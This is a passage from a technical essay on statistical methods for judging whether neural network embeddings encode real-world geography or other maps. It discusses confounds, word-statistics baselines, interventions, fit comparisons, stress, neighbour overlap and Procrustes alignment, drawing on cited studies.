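Correlating only the pairs within a country exposes the problem. In the ten-country example, all of these latent distances are zero, so the correlation is undefined. With a little random noise, it would average about zero. It is better to calculate the correlation separately for each country, because if large and small countries are pooled and the embeddings of towns in large countries are more spread out, r will be positive even if the order within each country is random.

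A partial correlation uses all the pairs but removes the effect of grouping. Let g be 0 for pairs in the same group and 1 for all others. Then

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\, r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

When a model swapped A with B and C with D on this road, r was 0.96. The group variable has a correlation of 0.988 with both lists of distances. Controlling for it removes the difference between the groups and leaves mostly the model's errors, so the partial correlation is −0.67.

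This correction removes only the average difference between same-group and different-group pairs. The ten-country embedding would still have a high partial correlation, because it puts the countries in the right order. To test for positions within countries, one can subtract from each distance the average for all pairs that link the same two countries. In the ten-country embedding, this leaves nothing to correlate. Both calculations are useful as descriptions, but a p-value for either would have the same problems as one from a partial Mantel test.

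### Similar distances from different features

If the glossy objects in a set of photographs also happen to be round, a system that represents only gloss and one that represents only shape would have similar distances between the photographs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues called this a second-order confound in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022) and tested how large its effect could be.

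Researchers trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then trained other copies of the network on the same photographs, but changed one pixel in each photograph at a location that indicated its category. For one version, they searched for ten locations whose distances from one another had a Spearman correlation above 0.90 with the distances between categories in the network trained on the unaltered photographs.

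The networks trained with these pixels classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and close to chance when it was absent, so they had learned to rely almost entirely on the pixel. Even so, on 50 test images that included the pixel, their distances matched the normal network's about as closely as two normal networks' distances match each other. The match was much weaker when the pixel locations were unrelated to the distances between categories. When the test images lacked the pixel, the match was weak for every version.

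Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area that responds to objects. Networks that relied on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels matched the monkeys' distances about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. The supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, gives p = 0.38 for the difference. Eight categories provide only 28 pairs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two kinds of network match equally well, but the result also held with all 3,200 images.

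In both experiments, the researchers created the confound by searching for it, so the results show that such a confound is possible but not that it is common. In their last experiment, they placed the pixels by hand according to a simple hierarchy, with animate things close together and away from inanimate things, and faces closer to faces than to bodies. Networks with these pixels matched scans of the human brain about as well as a normal network did, and better than networks with randomly placed pixels. This result is more worrying because colour, texture and shape could all follow the same hierarchy in ordinary photographs.

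Dujmović and colleagues say that their results don't show whether confounds explain any published finding. A later paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that the datasets in current and past research probably contain confounds.

In one defence of the method, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen argue that distances usefully summarise the information available to later stages of processing, whichever neurons carry it. Dujmović and colleagues agree, but this doesn't establish which property of the stimuli the information is about.

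One philosophical reply, holism, is that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. On this view, two systems with the same distances represent the same things by definition. The philosopher Paul Churchland defended comparisons of this kind in the 1990s and saw Laakso and Cottrell's method as a decisive answer to his critics. Two of those critics, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, replied that identical positions can mean different things. One person might place a dog at "small, medium" for size and speed, while another might place it at the same position for usefulness and furriness. Even if holism is right, the agreement in these experiments still depended on the test images.

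Dujmović and colleagues consider the method sound when one of the two distance matrices expresses a clear hypothesis. A matrix of distances in kilometres does, so their criticism applies less directly here than to comparisons between a network and a brain. But geographic distance correlates with climate, language and trade, and an embedding organised by any of these could also produce a high correlation. To distinguish these explanations, one can compare pairs of places for which they predict different distances. Seville is less than 200 km from Tangier, where people speak a different language, while Lisbon shares a language with Rio de Janeiro, thousands of kilometres away. An embedding organised by location should put Seville closer to Tangier than Lisbon is to Rio, and one organised by language should do the opposite.

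### The same function with different distances

Two networks can also compute the same outputs from embeddings with very different distances. In a network with two linear layers, the embedding is $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $W_2 h$. For any invertible matrix A,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)\,x$$

The embedding changes from h to Ah, while the output stays the same. If A stretches one dimension tenfold, the second layer divides that dimension by ten, but the order of the distances between embeddings may change.

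*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies this freedom in deep linear networks. When networks drifted at random among solutions that computed the same function, the correlations between their similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably. The correlations were stable only when an additional constraint allowed just one matrix. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two trained nonlinear networks both computed whether sums were odd or even, but their representations were less similar to each other than to those of a network that computed only simple linear features. The study used Euclidean distances, so features with high variance could dominate, as rogue dimensions do.

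Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, concludes that representational similarity analysis can't establish that such networks recognise objects by the same mechanism as the brain. The same reasoning applies to internal maps, because a correlation describes how the embeddings are arranged at one layer, and the next layer can use them in many different ways.

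### Is the map just word statistics?

Even if the distances reflect location rather than a confound, they may not show that a large language model has learned anything beyond which words appear together. As noted earlier, embeddings learned from co-occurrence counts alone have much the same shapes as Gemma's.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this objection on the data Gurnee and Tegmark used for their probes. Static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, also predicted the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. Language models did better on several tasks, sometimes by a lot. But where the study could examine this advantage, it came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. The order within a country or century, which is what a map or timeline would add, improved much less.

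Much of the remaining advantage came from distinguishing entities that share a name. Static vectors for specific Wikipedia entities, which represent Paris in France and Paris in Texas separately, matched Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on death years. These are fairly small models, so larger ones may still have an advantage. In an example from Karkada and colleagues, a language model's circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when the text makes clear that "May" is a month, whereas a fixed vector for "May" combines the month with the verb.

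The baseline should use the same items as the main test. Gurnee and Tegmark say that earlier attempts to recover geography from text statistics gave fairly weak correlations for a few hundred well-known cities. Those results can't serve as a baseline for a language model tested on tens of thousands of places, many of them obscure.

A good reply to the whole objection is that a map learned from statistics is still a map, just as an atlas compiled from travellers' reports would still be an atlas. The counts contain real information about geography.

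The circle of months supports this reply, because it survives the removal of the months' co-occurrences with each other. Karkada and colleagues explain this by treating the time of year, t, as a hidden variable that affects much of the vocabulary. Each seasonal word i has a peak time $t_i$, and its probability is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr)$$

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

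$$P(i, j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr)$$

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. Every seasonal word therefore carries the calendar, not only the names of the months. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, resetting the months changes only 144 of 625 million entries in the co-occurrence table, which barely affects its largest components.

The circle survives only if the embeddings are compressed, because embeddings with as many dimensions as words would roughly reproduce the altered entries. The circle that remains at 1,000 dimensions is very unlikely to reflect which months people mention together.

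Whether the baseline matters therefore depends on the claim. The success of static embeddings doesn't refute the claim that a language model represents geography, because static embeddings may represent it too. But a distance correlation no higher than the baseline's doesn't support the claim that a large model has built a spatial map that goes beyond word statistics.

### Does the model use the positions?

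One can test whether a model uses an embedding by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. For example, while a language model processes a question about how far Paris is from Berlin, one can add the Tokyo vector minus the Paris vector to its embedding of Paris. If the model calculates the answer from that embedding, the answer should now be close to the distance from Tokyo to Berlin. If the answer stays the same, the embedding encoded the position but the model didn't use it for this calculation, at least not at that layer.

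Karkada and colleagues point to cases where language models do use such structures, including arithmetic with months ("five months after November") and deciding when to start a new line. These tasks differ from geography, so each map has to be tested separately.

Looking only at the outputs can also mislead. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. They represented the street network as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as north or south-west. The models had to predict the next turn and never saw a map. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with randomly varied street lengths, and a third from random walks.

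Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, and linear probes could usually identify the current intersection. But legal turns are weak evidence of an internal map, because many intersections allow the same ones. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. They call this measure compression, and a perfect model scores 1. They also forced some detours by replacing the model's choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

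| Training routes | Intersection decoded | Compression | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variations | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes weren't just random. They conclude that the models are very far from having recovered the street map.

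Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they found a direction in the activations that signals that the taxi is there. They then replaced the taxi's encoded position with an intersection next to the destination. The model's next turn led to the destination in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. One success per intersection is a lenient standard. In a stricter test, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. The correct neighbour's signal grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

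They also found a "compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi went roughly that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had much more trouble reaching distant destinations. The model therefore uses separate mechanisms to find legal turns and to choose among them.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the reconstructed map looked so wrong because the model has a faithful map but sometimes misrepresents the taxi's position on it. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, so their signals overlap. When the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal for its true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can take over and produce an illegal turn. Removing the interfering signals made illegal turns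 much less likely. Errors concentrated in these situations wouldn't look random.

The compression scores have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model had encoded the correct intersection for every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. Those pairs failed because the complete routes were difficult.

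The two papers define a map somewhat differently. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by the outputs, so a model that produces illegal routes hasn't fully recovered the street network, whatever its activations contain. Beckmann and colleagues require an internal structure that matches the streets and that the model uses. By this definition, their interventions are good evidence for a map in the random-walk model. But that model handled detours best of the three, and a map in it doesn't imply a map in the other two, which nearly always failed with 10% detours.

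A correlation with kilometres would probably understate the random-walk model's map. Beckmann and colleagues divided the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns. For 91% of intersections, the embedding was closer in direction to its own group's average than to any other group's. Intersections that are close in Manhattan also have similar embeddings, but this relationship is weaker. Two corners at opposite ends of the island can therefore have similar embeddings if they allow the same turns. A low correlation doesn't rule out a map, either in this model or in the planning models whose embeddings contained positions that barely affected distance.

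### Controls for a map claim

Before treating a high distance correlation as evidence of an internal map, researchers should run at least four controls:

- Run the same test on an untrained network with the same architecture. *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox for comparing networks with brains and behaviour, uses random networks to show how much of a match comes from the architecture alone. The result can be well above chance. In the taxi study, a probe on an untrained transformer identified the correct intersection 10% of the time, although a random guess among 4,580 would be right about 0.02% of the time. The input itself gives the origin and every turn, and a random network can pass some of this on. City names could have a similar effect, because names that begin with "San" share a token and are often in the same part of the world.
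- Run it on static word embeddings, with the same cities and the same distance measure. What matters is how much higher the language model scores, and resampling the cities gives a margin of error for the difference.
- Keep some regions out of every decision. A distance correlation doesn't require a fitted map, but researchers still choose a layer, a distance measure and perhaps a projection. If they choose the layer with the highest ρ for European cities, they should report its ρ for cities elsewhere.
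- Intervene on the embeddings, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. Without this comparison, an altered output may only show that the model is easy to disturb.

An intervention can also test whether a model uses positions or just recognises individual places. In the first road example, towns B and C, at kilometres 1 and 3, had the vectors (5, 5) and (11, 13). Their midpoint, (8, 9), corresponds to kilometre 2, where there is no town. If a model calculates with positions, inserting (8, 9) and asking for the distance to D, at kilometre 7, should give about 5. A model that has memorised a separate list of distances for each town has no list for kilometre 2, and might answer 6 (the distance from B), 4 (the distance from C) or something unrelated.

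## What should be measured besides the two coefficients?

Comparing Pearson's r with Spearman's ρ only indirectly tests whether an embedding preserves proportions or just order, and it can mislead. When 10 was added to every latent distance, both coefficients were 1 even though the ratios between distances were wrong. A more direct test is to fit the relationship each hypothesis predicts and compare the errors.

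Multidimensional scaling already has names for the three relationships. *A comparison of two techniques for bibliometric mapping* (2010) describes ratio scaling as fitting a line without an intercept, interval scaling as fitting any line, and ordinal scaling as fitting any monotone function. With x for the true distance and y for the latent distance, these are

$$y \approx ax, \qquad y \approx ax + b, \qquad y \approx f(x)$$

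where a is positive and f never falls as x grows.

### Fitting the three relationships

Ordinary least squares gives the two lines. The monotone curve comes from isotonic regression, which works like this:

1. Sort the pairs by true distance and write down their latent distances in that order.
2. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average.
3. If the new average is lower than the value before it, merge that value in too, and continue until nothing falls.

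When A and B swapped vectors on the four-place road, the latent distances in order of true distance were 5, 15, 10, 20, 35 and 30. Isotonic regression averages 15 with 10 and 35 with 30, which gives 5, 12.5, 12.5, 20, 32.5 and 32.5. This is the non-decreasing sequence with the smallest squared error. Interpolating between these values at a new pair's true distance gives a prediction of its latent distance.

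The next table shows the errors of the three fits on those distortions of the same road that keep the distances in order. Errors are in standard deviations of the latent distances, so an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average distance.

| Latent distance | Proportional line | Line with intercept | Monotone curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to true distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
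| Square root | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 10 + true distance | 2.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturating | 5.66 | 0.62 | 0 |

When r is positive, the line with an intercept has an error of √(1 − r²) on the data used to fit it. Pearson's r therefore determines the second column but not the first, which is the one that tests for metric structure.

The square-root row has an r of 0.99, but its Shepard diagram is visibly curved. Latent distance rises by 0.41 between 1 and 2 kilometres and by only 0.20 between 6 and 7. The best-fitting straight line runs above the points at both ends and below them in the middle. Kaldera, Li and colleagues (2026) create this kind of distortion on purpose in *Learning a Task-Adaptive Low-Dimensional Semantic Space for Improved Visual Classification*. They divide the distances between classes by the largest distance, then raise them to a power of at most 1 (a power of ½ is the square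 root). This moves similar classes apart without changing the order of the distances.

### Holding out items instead of pairs

The monotone curve always fits the original data at least as well as a rising line, because a rising line is itself monotone. A fair comparison therefore needs data on new items.

Suppose Reykjavik's embedding makes all its latent distances too long. If a researcher holds out a fifth of the pairs at random, most of Reykjavik's pairs remain in the training data. Many of them have similar true distances, so the fitted curve can rise in that range to fit them, and it will then predict Reykjavik's held-out pairs too well.

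With 50 cities, one can fit the curves to the 780 pairs among 40 of them and test on the 45 pairs among the other ten, leaving out the 400 pairs that mix the two groups. Averaging over several splits gives a steadier result, and resampling the cities gives a margin of error for the difference between two fits. Test pairs that are farther apart than any training pair are best left out, because isotonic regression doesn't determine how the curve continues past the training data. The test also needs some short distances. If all the cities were between 500 and 600 km apart, it would be hard to tell a line through zero from one that misses it.

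Renninger fitted one flexible curve in roughly this way, using AlphaEarth's satellite embeddings of 992 cities. With cities held out, the curve explained 41% of the variance in the angle between two cities' embeddings. The angle rose mainly over the first 5,000 km, so a proportional line would probably fit poorly at longer distances. Fitting one to the same cities would measure the size of that error.

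Whether a curved relationship matters depends on the use. It is harmless for predicting which members of a network are connected. *A Theoretical Perspective on Link Prediction Heuristics* (2026) points out that this task requires only the order of latent distances, not accurate estimates of them.

### Stress

Kruskal's stress condenses the error of the monotone fit into one number. If $\hat{y}_k$ is the fitted value for pair k, his two versions are

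$$S_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}{\sum_k y_k^2}}, \qquad S_2 = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}}$$

For the road with A and B exchanged, S₁ is 0.09 and S₂ is 0.19. *Majorizing Stress Formula Two* (de Leeuw, 2024) reports that Kruskal used S₁ for some time and later tended to recommend S₂.

For embeddings, S₂ is usually safer than S₁. In the nearly equidistant construction, the six latent distances ran from 1.005 to 1.030. If they were in exactly the reverse of the true order, the best-fitting monotone curve would be a flat line. S₁ would then be 0.008, which looks almost perfect, while S₂ would be 1, the worst possible value.

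Stress can also test whether distances are proportional. In metric scaling, *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) computes it from a proportional fit instead of a monotone one. The scale must be fitted because latent units have no fixed size. In *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025), Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues computed stress without fitting the scale for three two-dimensional plots of a standard dataset of iris flowers, one of which had its points placed at random. Just by resizing the plots, they could produce all six possible rankings by stress, and at large sizes the random plot had the lowest stress.

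They propose choosing the scale that minimises the error:

$$\min_{\alpha > 0} \frac{\sum_k (x_k - \alpha y_k)^2}{\sum_k x_k^2} = 1 - \cos^2(x, y)$$

Solving for α gives the right-hand side, so the measure is the cosine similarity of the two lists of distances in another form. Like cosine similarity, it needs a comparison with shuffled items.

Software for the monotone fit may require the user to choose how to treat equal true distances. *Yet Another Smacof* (2025) offers three approaches. Under the usual definitions, the primary approach lets tied pairs have different fitted values, the secondary approach forces their fitted values to be equal, and the tertiary approach only requires the averages of the tied groups to be in order. The choice can matter when true distances are whole numbers, such as the number of moves in a game.

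### Short distances and single items

A good fit over all pairs can hide poor agreement among nearby items. Analysing the pairs separately in bands of true distance, such as 0–500 km and 500–1,000 km, can reveal this. Correlations will be lower within bands because the range is narrower, so the slope of latent distance against true distance is worth reporting too. The narrower range makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. With metric structure, the slope should be the same in every band.

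*DIRESA, a distance-preserving nonlinear dimension reduction technique based on regularized autoencoders* (2024) compares distances over all points with distances among near neighbours. De Paepe and De Cruz wanted to search compressed weather records for past patterns similar to a given one, so the shortest distances mattered most. They used nine methods to compress states of the Lorenz '63 system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection, into two dimensions. They then correlated each point's distances before and after compression and averaged the results.

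Pearson's r ranged from 0.92 to 0.997 over all distances, but from 0.71 to 0.86 among each point's 50 nearest neighbours. The method with the highest local Pearson correlation ranked only seventh of nine over all distances, and sixth by local Spearman correlation. Some of the drop in r reflects the narrower range of distances among neighbours. De Paepe and De Cruz also chose the 50 neighbours in the compressed space, which suits a search there but misses points that were originally close and ended up far apart. To test an embedding, it is better to choose neighbours by their original distance, or both ways.

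A separate coefficient for each item can show which items are misplaced. In an earlier example, a road had places A to E at kilometres 0, 1, 3, 7 and 100, and the model exchanged C and D. Pearson's r over all pairs was 0.998, but Spearman's ρ for the distances from a single place is 0.8 for A, B and E and 0.4 for C and D.

### Nearest neighbours

Another local measure is the share of each item's k nearest neighbours in the world that are also among its k nearest in the model. For an unrelated embedding of n items, the expected share is k/(n − 1).

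Renninger's study shows how much nearest-neighbour agreement can differ from a correlation over all pairs. Renninger calculated two distances between each pair of 1,000 cities. One was the angle between the cities' average embeddings, and the other compared the ten directions in which embeddings varied most within each city. Over all 499,500 pairs, the two distances had a ρ of 0.703, higher than in any of 999 random relabellings. But only 33.8% of cities had the same nearest neighbour by both measures, and the sets of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by 53.9% on average.

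Both distances come from the model, so this doesn't test whether AlphaEarth represents geography. The overlaps are far above the 0.1% and 1% expected by chance, and Renninger reads them as evidence of shared local structure. But someone looking for the city most similar to Leeds could easily get a different answer depending on which distance they used. Such differences barely affect the correlation, because at most 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs are nearest neighbours by a given measure.

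A tiny error can also change a city's nearest neighbours if two other cities are almost equally close to it. Reporting the overlap for several values of k, such as 1, 5 and 10, helps to distinguish these changes from real disagreement.

### Triplets and quadruplets

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* proposes two measures for comparing representations. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of questions of the form "is A closer to B than to C?" that have the same answer in both representations. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) is the same share for questions of the form "is A closer to B than C is to D?", with four different items. A test of an embedding would compare its answers with those given by real-world distances.

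A TSI of 0.8 means that 80% of the triplets agree. If the spaces are unrelated and there are no ties, both indices average 0.5. Ties lower this baseline, which falls to 0.3 if 40% of the comparisons are tied in one space and none in the other.

Without ties, a TSI of 1 means that every item has the same k nearest neighbours in both spaces, for every k. It doesn't guarantee a QSI of 1. In the paper's example, points at 0, 1, D and D + 2, with D large, form two distant pairs. Moving the last point to D + 1 leaves TSI at 1 but lowers QSI to ⅓, because the points in the second pair are no longer farther apart than those in the first. Conversely, exchanging A and B on the four-place road leaves QSI at 1 but lowers TSI to 0.83.

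Both indices are still insensitive to proportions. If the last point in the paper's example moved to D + 1.1, the distance within the second pair would shrink by almost half, but both indices would remain at 1.

These indices are closely related to Kendall's τ. Without ties, the share of all comparisons in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. For 100 items, about 96% of those comparisons involve four different items, so τ gives nearly the same information as QSI. TSI adds more because it covers only the 4% that involve a shared item.

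The paper's experiments compare the indices with other measures of similarity between networks, including the widely used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For unrelated random data, TSI and QSI stayed near 0.5, while CKA varied greatly with the number of items and dimensions. This stable baseline is an advantage over CKA but not over r or ρ, which average zero over random shuffles of the items.

When the researchers moved 2% of the points by increasing amounts, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap eventually fell almost to zero. TSI can't fall below about 0.94 in this case if the spaces were originally identical, because 94% of triplets contain no moved point. The researchers attribute the fall in neighbour overlap to its use of dot products, which can make one extreme point a neighbour of every other point. Euclidean distance would avoid that problem. However, TSI's robustness also means that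 an embedding could badly misplace 2% of cities and still have a TSI of 0.94.

The indices also gave plausible results on trained models. As an image classifier trained, the similarity between its current and final representations rose steadily from about 0.5 to 1. Its representations also became more similar to the final representations of a second classifier trained from a different random start, but didn't match them completely. For three sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the indices showed agreement between image and text representations rising with model size, whereas CKA fell from the medium to the large version.

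For large collections, a random sample of about 18,400 triplets is enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of items. That margin covers only the error from sampling triplets, so estimating how TSI would vary with other cities requires resampling the cities as well.

### Procrustes alignment

Procrustes alignment compares positions, whereas the measures so far compare distances. It moves, rotates and rescales the embedding to fit the true layout as closely as possible. Let X be the table of true positions, with one row per item, and Z the table of embeddings. If Z has more dimensions, X gets extra columns of zeros.

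1. Subtract the mean from every column of X and Z.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $Z^\top X = U \Sigma V^\top$, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is diagonal.
3. Rotate the embeddings by $Q = UV^\top$ and multiply them by $s = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma / \lVert Z \rVert^2$, where tr Σ is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖Z‖² the sum of the squared entries of Z.
4. Compare each row of sZQ with the same row of X.

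The share of the squared spread of the true positions that remains unexplained is

$$1 - \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2 \, \lVert Z \rVert^2}$$

Unlike a correlation, the alignment gives an error in kilometres for each place, so a reader can see which places to check first. With A and B exchanged on the four-place road, A and B have the largest errors, at 1.06 km and 0.90 km, while D is off by 0.15 km and C by 0.01 km.

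Procrustes error and Pearson's r can disagree about which embedding is better. Exchanging A and B gives an r of 0.93 and a Procrustes error of 7%, the share of the squared spread left unexplained. The square-root distortion has a higher r, 0.99, but leaves 27% unexplained because the road turns corners in the embedding. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) suggests that the two measures are nearly interchangeable for models of the same kind. They had a correlation of −0.99 over 4,005 pairs of topic models, which sort words and documents into themes.

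*Information-Theoretic Quality Metric of Low-Dimensional Embeddings* (2025) found almost no correlation between distance-based measures and Local Procrustes, which aligns small neighbourhoods one at a time. It concludes that preserving distances does not directly imply preserving geometric structure, but this holds only when the distances are not preserved exactly, because an embedding with every distance exactly right also has the right arrangement.

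Procrustes alignment is also much harder to satisfy than a linear probe, because it can't stretch one direction more than another. For example, if 100 cities are spread evenly in all directions over a flat map, a nearly equidistant embedding could have a ρ of 1 and an r of about 0.98 with the true distances. A linear probe could fit all 100 positions exactly, but Procrustes alignment would leave about 98% of the variance unexplained.

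Aligning the whole embedding with the cities' locations can be too strict a test. If 10% of an embedding's variance forms a perfect map and the rest is unrelated to location, the alignment leaves 90% of the variance unexplained. To look for such a map, one can choose a few directions using half of the cities and align only those directions on the other half.

### A procedure

The R package *smacof*, by Mair, De Leeuw and colleagues, includes ratio, interval and ordinal scaling, permutation tests and Procrustes alignment. Most of the steps below need only a few lines of code in any statistics language.

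1. Choose the true distance, the layer and the latent distance in advance. Otherwise, choose them on half of the items and report results for the other half. Without this step, a high score may only reflect the search for one.
2. Draw the Shepard diagram. If it splits into separate bands for pairs within and between groups, the model may represent only the groups, and the remaining steps should also be run within each group.
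3. Compute r and ρ, with intervals from resampling the items. If both intervals include zero, the distances give no clear evidence of an overall layout. Nearby items may still be in the right arrangement, or a few directions may contain a map.
4. Compare the three fits on held-out items. If the proportional line predicts about as well as the others, and the interval for the difference is narrow, the result supports metric structure over the range tested. If adding an intercept helps but allowing a curve doesn't, differences between distances survive but ratios don't. If the monotone curve is clearly best, the relationship is curved, and a small error supports ordinal structure only. If no fit beats the average, distance in the world doesn't predict distance in the model.
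5. Repeat the analysis in bands of true distance. If the slope is steady at short range and near zero at long range, the model separates near from far but barely distinguishes far from very far.
6. Compute neighbour overlap, TSI and a coefficient for each item. If ρ is high but neighbour overlap is near chance, only the coarse layout is right. If a few items score much lower than the rest, the model has probably misplaced those items.
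7. Align the embedding with the true positions, and test the alignment on held-out items. A small error means that the whole embedding is close to a scaled copy of the layout. If only a few selected directions align well, the embedding contains a map, but its ordinary distances mostly reflect other things.
8. Run the same tests on an untrained network and on static word embeddings, then change the embeddings and see whether the outputs change as the map predicts. Only a model that passes this last test gives good evidence of using the map.
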